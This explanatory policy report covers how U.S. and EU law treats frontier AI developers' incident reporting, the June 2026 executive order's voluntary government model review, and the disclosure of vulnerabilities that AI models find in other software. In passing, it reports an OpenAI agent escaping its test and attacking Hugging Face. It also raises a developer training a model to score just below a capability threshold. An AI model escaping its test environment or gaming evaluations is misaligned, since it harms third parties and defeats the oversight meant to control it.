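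The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted on July 1 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. The draft asserts that a law like Colorado's is preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. As of late November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling displacing a state AI law.

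The administration has had more success with political pressure. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

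### Preemption in Congress

Congress could preempt state laws directly, but it has not done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed preemption for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on July 23. It covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly concern these areas, so the bill as introduced could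 remove the only binding U.S. reporting duties written for frontier developers, depending on how courts read "new".

Trahan has since changed course, publishing an outline on November 19 that would make the federal rules a minimum standard, so state laws offering more protection would remain in force. The new version would also expand the reporting of safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

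Under a federal floor, someone would have to decide which law is more protective. For example, if the federal law gave developers 10 days to report any theft of weights, while New York gave them 72 hours to report a theft that had injured someone, New York's deadline would be shorter but would cover fewer thefts. A court could compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision, and the two methods might give different answers. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it is unclear how the bill would handle this.

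Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027, which makes broad preemption less likely. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The technology industry is still pressing for uniform rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued at a December 1 panel that inconsistent state requirements are especially costly for smaller companies. This argument is weaker for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

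### CIRCIA and the general cybersecurity rules

Frontier developers may soon have a federal reporting duty because they are large technology companies. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

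The duty does not apply until CISA issues a final rule. The agency published a proposal in April 2024, missed several target dates, and sent a final version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. The review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a law firm's article in National Law Review, predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

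The 2024 proposal has no category for AI developers, but it would probably cover the largest ones. It applies to companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, that are too big to count as small businesses. It also covers some companies of any size, such as those that knowingly supply software or IT services to the federal government. One security executive estimates that about 316,000 organizations would have to comply, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). Industry and members of Congress have complained that the proposal covers too many companies, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* cautions that CISA may redefine who is covered.

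CIRCIA would fill one of the gaps in the state laws. If an intruder stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would probably have to report the theft as a substantial loss of confidentiality within 72 hours, even if no one was injured. If it did not, CISA could demand information, issue a subpoena and ultimately have the government go to court.

The law would be less useful when a developer's model is the attacker, because the organization that suffers the incident has to report it. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, the duty would fall on Hugging Face, if the rule covers that company, not OpenAI. The victim also may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

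Some developers already have narrower federal duties. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of determining that it is material. Defense contractors whose contracts contain a standard cybersecurity clause must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours. As under CIRCIA, an incident triggers the duty to report. CIRCIA applies only to events that "actually" jeopardize information or a system, which excludes a flaw that nobody has exploited. Once an attacker has exploited a flaw, the company must describe it, if it can, in its report to CISA.

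## What does the June 2026 executive order ask of frontier developers?

While CISA finishes its incident reporting rule, the main federal policy written for frontier developers is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026. Section 3 invites developers to have the government test how well their models can hack, and to give it early access to the models that score high enough. Many of the practical terms are in a separate framework, which the White House finished in August but had not published by mid-October.

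### Section 3, clause by clause

Under Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) had 60 days to set up the system.

Clause (a) provides for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. "Such a determination" could refer to the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both.

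The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. The public also has no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually can comment on federal standards.

Clause (a) does not require the developer's consent for designation. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes a post by Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA could test a released model much as any customer could, but it would normally need the developer's help to test an unreleased one. The label imposes no duty on the developer, but it affects who may get help obtaining the model, because section 2 directs CISA to facilitate access to covered frontier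 models, where appropriate, for government agencies and for critical infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals.

Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework. It has three parts, under which developers can:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing qualifies as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
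- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days in the second part come before release to the trusted partners, and that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, like many summaries, mistakenly describes the 30 days as coming before release to the public.

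Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to several banks and power companies on March 31, 2027. If the NSA designates the model and the developer takes part, the government could have access from March 1. The developer and the government would have chosen the banks and power companies together. Under section 3, the developer could release the model to the public at any time after March 31, or not at all.

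The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes. A bank that gets the model early can use it to find vulnerabilities in its own systems sooner than a rival that has to wait for access.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing system, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that objected to a designation, or to how officials handled its model, would have to sue under some other law.

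### A test of capability, with no duty to report flaws

The order's provisions on vulnerabilities, including the clearinghouse, are in section 2 and concern software. Section 3 does not mention vulnerabilities, and it does not require a developer to tell the government about a jailbreak, a theft of weights or a bug in its app.

The benchmark measures a model's ability to hack other systems, not flaws in the model itself. A model that is poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it were easy to jailbreak.

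Officials could still learn about model flaws during a review. The order does not specify whether the NSA tests models with their safeguards switched off. If the safeguards stay on, testers might have to find a jailbreak before they could measure anything. The Congressional Research Service also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their red-teaming results. Answering would be voluntary, whereas the rescinded Executive Order 14110 required developers to hand over such results. The Service adds that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

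Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to access data unlawfully. It rests on binding law but creates no new duty. Ropes & Gray advises companies that deploy agents to check whether their agents' behavior could expose them to liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

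### How 90 days became 30

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for approving new medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made review mandatory.

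A later draft asked for 90 days of access. Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, reportedly led the opposition to that draft. Breaking Defense reports that when the 30-day version appeared, Sacks called the change "a game changer" because AI companies could comply without delaying their releases.

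That is plausible for a company that already spends a month on final testing, since the government could work during the same month. The shorter period is harder for the agencies. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* notes that CISA's staff had fallen from 3,400 to 2,200, and that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had only 20 to 30 full-time employees.

### The unpublished framework

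On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went through the framework with companies at the White House.

Accounts of who attended differ. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Two days later, a source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies attended, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. The accounts may differ partly because there was more than one meeting that day. Officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so the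 companies that saw it are partly relying on memory.

Almost everything known about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4, gives these details:

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
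- During the 30 days, access is restricted, the models stay in high-security environments, and detailed logs record who uses them.
- Officials from across the administration carry out the review, rather than a single agency.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release. This makes the test results more relevant to the public version but leaves less time to fix anything the reviewers find.

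A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September 9, reports that the final framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was such an incident, and OpenAI disclosed its role less than two weeks before the framework's deadline. The report does not address whether the framework includes a confidential way to report such incidents. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to "you know what I mean".

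### Does the order cover only closed models?

The order does not mention open or closed models. Some accounts claim that the government's review covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. This claim goes back to the August 4 Axios report on the framework, which cited several people briefed on the meetings. Fortune repeated it on August 6, attributing it to "reports". The claim may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it against the framework itself.

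If the claim is right, the framework is narrower than the order. The NSA director could designate an open-weight model based on its score on the benchmark, but the framework would offer its developer no process for early access. According to the same sources, the framework also states that it does not restrict open models after release. It is unclear whether a developer could volunteer an open model for review before release. Such a review might be especially useful because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

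### Is participation really voluntary?

The most detailed argument that it is not comes from Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The left-leaning think tank relies mainly on what the government did in the weeks after the order:

- On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them.
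- On June 26, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. It said publicly that the government had requested this and knew who the partners were.
- On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day.

The Center for American Progress concludes that a company which has seen this happen to Anthropic is not free to refuse a request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, similarly describes the order as a de facto involuntary system of licensing or preapproval.

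Critics also point to procurement. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, Tom's Hardware reports. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The dispute was about the terms on which the government could use Anthropic's models and began before the order, so the designation was not a penalty for refusing a review, but it shows how much the government can hurt a developer that disagrees with it.

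The order's text supports describing it as voluntary. Clause (c) rules out licensing under section 3, and the order contains no penalty for declining. Just Security adds that a mandatory system would have needed a statutory basis, and the order invokes no statute. The Business Software Alliance, which represents major software and AI companies, welcomed the order as "a voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

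Companies also have their own reasons to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to government testing in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so before the order, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models. Just Security suggests that the leading companies stand to gain from a system that makes them the government's partners and leaves out smaller competitors. Their participation is therefore weak evidence of coercion.

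The Center for American Progress overstates the legal point when it calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order, because clause (c) limits only what section 3 authorizes and the Commerce Department used a different power. The practical point is stronger. A developer can refuse the review without breaking any law, but because of that same limit, clause (c) would not protect it if the department then imposed export controls on its model. However, none of the three events was a response to a company declining the framework, which did not exist until August.

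The clearest test would come if a developer released a covered model without offering the government early access. Because the designations may be secret, outsiders might not know it had happened. Participation could also become expected without any government pressure. Ropes & Gray notes that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become de facto standards of care, so a company that stays out may find it harder to defend itself if something goes wrong.

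### How much needs to be secret?

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Asked why the White House would not publish the framework, an official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A detailed test of offensive hacking could show attackers which techniques the best models can carry out, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold.

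In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) accepts that evaluations should not reveal information that would help someone launch an attack. But he argues that the government could protect those details with targeted restrictions and still publish the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria. In his view, an outside evaluation should give people a reason to trust the developer's claims, and a secret evaluation cannot do that. People may suspect favoritism if the government clears a model and retaliation if it blocks one.

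On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking Trump to release the framework. The 26 other signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity. The groups conceded that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework. But they objected that secrecy favors the largest companies, which have seen the rules, and that Congress needs the framework to write its own rules.

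The case for secrecy is much weaker for the definition of a covered model and the rules for taking part, because a developer needs to know both to decide whether to volunteer. Semafor wrote on the day of the August briefing that companies left out of it could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

A classified test can still have outside checks. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners. It admits that adding an assessor would take time, which could be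 a problem when the government has at most 30 days.

The public has lost another source of information about model flaws. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes. The center was still not publishing in November. By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials there had been asked to report informally to the White House, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

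### The September accord and the October task force

On September 29, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that provides for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on their models. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* describes it as voluntary and apparently without legal force. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. The order also calls for a proposed federal definition of the term, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. As the press describes it, this order does not change the terms of section 3.

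The framework had not been published as of October 13. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed that day what outsiders still did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

The task force that Trump announced on October 4 could matter more for vulnerability reporting. The Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report to the president. Its charter reportedly covers whether AI companies should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

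A duty to report attempts to bypass safeguards would go further than any U.S. or EU rule now in force, because it could cover failed jailbreaks. It would also need a threshold, since users of popular chatbots constantly try to get around safeguards, and a legal basis. Clayton has said the group will look at existing law and at what Congress could do, but Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, El Cronista reports.

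On December 3, members of the task force met the accord's signatories to set dates. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the same date, they will announce a process for controls meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The White House's account of the meeting mentions no commitment to report flaws or incidents to the government.

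## What must be done with the flaws that AI models find in other software?

No EU or U.S. rule now in force generally requires a developer to report a flaw that its model finds in someone else's software. The developer may tell the software's supplier, tell a government, or keep quiet. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 sets up a federal clearinghouse for such flaws, but only "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry". What happens to a flaw found by AI depends mostly on the developer's own policies.

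### When a duty does arise

The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on components comes closest to a general duty. From December 11, 2027, it will cover flaws in third-party code that a developer builds into its own products. The Act's 24-hour reporting duty already applies if an attacker has exploited such a flaw in the developer's product. But if a model finds a critical flaw in a hospital's scheduling software, and the model's developer neither sells that software nor uses it in a product, EU law lets the developer decide what to do next.

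The EU's AI Office may also learn of a flaw indirectly. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face counts as a serious incident, a signatory of the Code of Practice must describe the chain of events to the AI Office. That description would normally include the software flaw that let the agent out of its test. The Code's reporting measure does not require the signatory to tell the company whose software had the flaw.

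A developer can also take on a duty voluntarily by joining the CVE pilot or by promising a customer that it will report any flaws its model finds in the customer's systems.

Section 2 of the order has produced one binding rule, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04. It requires federal civilian agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and gives them more freedom in handling the rest. Such directives generally do not apply to private companies, according to Mondaq. A developer that knows of a vulnerability in software that agencies use has no duty under the directive to tell them.

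### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The question became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and people feared that AI could hack software before anyone had secured it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Mythos models to organizations that secure critical software, so that they could find flaws first.

According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing partners used AI models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic itself identified another 5,500 from April to October by scanning open-source software. Over 33,000 of the flaws have received a rating of critical or high severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

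On these figures, partners found more than 20 times as many flaws as Anthropic did. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers only flaws that Anthropic itself discovers, so the partners decide what happens to most Glasswing findings. A bank can fix a bug in its own code, but if the bug is in a product it bought, its contracts and habits determine whether it tells the supplier.

At first, confidentiality agreements also restricted what partners could pass on. According to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, an Anthropic spokeswoman said that partners had asked for the agreements and that the company had since adapted them so that key information could spread. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had been pressing for this in private. The change allows partners to share findings but does not require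 them to.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access. Existing Glasswing members move into the least restricted tier, which is for organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids and flight systems. Anthropic vets its members together with the U.S. government.

### Whom developers tell, and how long they wait

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published policies for flaws they find in other people's software. The table draws on Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

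| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | The supplier or maintainer, privately | The supplier or maintainer, privately |
| Who else may hear before a fix | An outside coordinator, if the maintainer does not reply within 15 days | CISA, other response teams or the public, in certain circumstances |
| Time before publication | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 days for others; 90 days for flaws reported before January 1, 2027 | No fixed time; OpenAI usually waits for consent |
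| If attackers are already exploiting the flaw | 7 days, with a possible 7-day extension | OpenAI may publish without consent |
| Who checks the finding | Generally a human security researcher | A security engineer |

Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw to an open-source project on March 1, 2027. If nobody has replied by March 16, Anthropic aims to bring in a coordinator, who would have about two weeks before the planned publication on March 31. If the maintainers are making progress and ask for more time, they may get until April 14. If they release a patch on March 20, Anthropic can announce the flaw then, but would generally hold back the full technical details until April 19 so users have time to install the patch.

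Anthropic announced the shorter deadlines on November 16 in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The old deadlines were based on the assumptions that people write fixes at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same bug soon. Anthropic now believes both assumptions are wrong, because models can help write fixes and different models are increasingly likely to find the same bug.

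Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, is making a similar change for similar reasons. It publishes details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists, and will cut this to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and 30 days on January 3, 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Unlike Anthropic, it will use one deadline for all flaws, arguing that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a bug. Even if that is true, severity affects how much damage they can do, so it is reasonable to give maintainers longer to fix minor bugs.

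Shorter deadlines also put pressure on the people who write the fixes, many of whom are volunteers. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up" (ITPro, *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*). Anthropic tries to reduce the burden by including a candidate patch when it can and by agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

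Neither maintainers nor the public can enforce these deadlines. OpenAI reserves the right to deviate from its policy and states that the policy creates no contract. Anthropic describes its deadlines as aims and has let some pass. In June, the security firm VulnCheck counted 10 unpublished findings that were past the 90-day deadline. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious bugs whose deadlines had expired. The extension may well have been the safer choice, but Anthropic could grant it without anyone else's approval.

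### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

VulnCheck's count of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. But in August, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of flaws attackers exploit was not growing from year to year. The immediate problem is the amount of work the new reports create.

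By November 2, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected flaws counted before anyone checks them, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as valid. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and to its knowledge the maintainers had patched 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

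The same site has a public ledger that lists individual findings but hides their details until the disclosure period ends. Garrity counted only 217 findings marked as fixed, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The ledger may lag behind the headline count of 629 patches, but on either count, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. However, Anthropic had added 4,613 findings to the ledger since September, so some maintainers had had only a few weeks to fix them.

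The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they examined. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports, analyzed 34, and found that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities.

Both results can be accurate. The reviewers' figure includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. It excludes the 3,225 reports, nearly two-thirds of the total, that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without the same independent check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Sending reports this way saves Anthropic's reviewers time but leaves the maintainers to sort real flaws from false alarms. Findings that no human has reviewed fall outside the new disclosure deadlines.

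Garrity counted 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries as duplicates. Maintainers are likely to receive even more duplicates when several companies search the same code with similar models. A central body could save them a lot of work by removing the duplicates first.

### What an early leak can do

While maintainers work through the backlog, more people learn about unfixed flaws. In October 2026, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites, and reported two critical flaws. News of the flaws got out early, and the PHP project shipped emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

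Many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

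PHP's source code is public, so an attacker who hears a rumor of a critical flaw has good reason to search for it with a model. Even a vague leak can shorten the time defenders have to respond. No EU or U.S. rule had required the researchers to report the flaws, and the embargo depended on everyone who knew about them staying silent. The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting duty could have applied only later, to companies that sell products containing PHP, once they learned of an attack on those products.

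### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

The administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the order created, on July 14, 2026, and the White House (2026) announced that it was already receiving and prioritizing vulnerabilities. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

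Gold Eagle feeds reports into an older platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon has run VINCE since 2020, and CISA uses it as its main tool for coordinated disclosure. CISA's August description, as reported by ExecutiveGov, implies this sequence:

1. A company or researcher submits a report of an AI-found vulnerability to Gold Eagle.
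2. Gold Eagle checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it.
3. If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE.
4. CERT/CC's analysts work with the supplier and the finder on a fix and a publication date.

According to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA aims in the last step to publish at the same time as the supplier and the finder. People who find flaws without AI should keep using VINCE directly.

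Gold Eagle also has a role in repairs. A White House official told The Record that a team of government and industry engineers would help prioritize and fix flaws. The agencies also want to coordinate scanning so that two organizations do not both pay to search the same code.

Participation in the clearinghouse carries no duty to report, as National Law Review points out. The government cannot use the clearinghouse to make developers submit their findings, to stop them from publishing those findings, or to make suppliers write patches. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites the agency's statutory authority to "detect, identify, and receive" information about vulnerabilities, but that authority does not include a power to demand the information from developers. The main pressure on a supplier that is slow to fix a flaw is still the prospect that someone will publish it.

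At launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect the confidentiality of reports or whether regulators could use them. A developer deciding whether to report several thousand unpatched flaws would want to know both.

### Experts' doubts about the clearinghouse

A month after the launch, security experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive doubted that Gold Eagle could have much effect. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for it. He argued that the private sector was already doing the job well, that Congress had assigned the government's part to CISA, and that the administration should restaff that agency. Several industry projects do similar work, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena.

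Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, was more open to the idea. She thought checking reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. But she doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive adds that reports could wait for weeks or months. She also objected to Treasury leading the effort, because researchers and suppliers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and CISA rather than with Treasury.

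Her most serious objection is that a central store of unpatched flaws is "a juicy target for adversaries". One break-in could give an intruder what would otherwise take break-ins at many companies. The PHP episode involved two flaws, but a breach of Gold Eagle or VINCE could expose thousands, depending on how long the platforms keep the details.

Officials have answered some of these questions. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyze and prioritize reports before analysts see them. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and does not replace them. On leaks, the White House official said at the launch that administrators were still building a system to distribute information about vulnerabilities safely.

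Choosing Carnegie Mellon may also help with trust. Its institute is a federally funded research center, and such centers must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. National Law Review suggests that this makes the institute a suitable custodian for sensitive data. But the Defense Department sponsors the institute, and the law limits how other agencies, such as Treasury, can give it work.

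The reply about automation is only partly convincing. Automation can shorten the queue at CERT/CC, but maintainers appear to have a longer one, judging by the figures in Anthropic's ledger. Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, thought worries about validation were already somewhat out of date because companies had become better at recognizing false reports. He thought the government would be more useful telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it. Gold Eagle will probably help most if its engineers write patches and help hospitals and utilities install them.

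### The temporary protections of the 2015 Act

A company that shares information about a flaw may worry about lawsuits, antitrust claims or a regulator using the information against it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for companies that voluntarily share defensive measures, such as a way to block an attack, or "cyber threat indicators", which include security vulnerabilities. It covers sharing with other companies as well as with the government.

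The Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Congress renewed it only until December 11, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the Act had already lapsed briefly during the fall 2025 government shutdown and again earlier in 2026. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech.

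The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the Act through 2035. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that on December 3 senators were still negotiating a package that might carry the defense bill, and that Majority Leader John Thune said the text might come out that weekend. The protections will lapse after December 11 unless Congress passes the defense bill or another short extension.

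The White House official said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act. Reporting would still be legal if the Act lapsed, and researchers disclosed flaws for decades before 2015. A lapse would more likely affect large companies, whose lawyers might advise against sharing findings in bulk. Even with the Act in force, Mondaq advises companies to check whether the Act's protections cover everything they do through Gold Eagle, and suggests that contracts could fill any gaps.

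### The EU's voluntary channels

For flaws found by AI, the EU relies on national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) instead of a clearinghouse. Under Article 12 of the NIS2 directive, each member state names one CSIRT as its coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. Anyone can report a flaw to the coordinator, anonymously if they wish. The coordinator contacts the supplier, helps the finder, and negotiates a timetable for publication. If the flaw could have a significant impact in several countries, those countries' coordinators work together.

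Article 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act also allows anyone to notify a CSIRT or ENISA of a vulnerability in a product the Act covers. A voluntary report creates no new obligations for whoever makes it, which should reassure developers worried about drawing a regulator's attention. But the CSIRT may deal with mandatory reports first, and in mid-October the Single Reporting Platform still did not accept voluntary ones.

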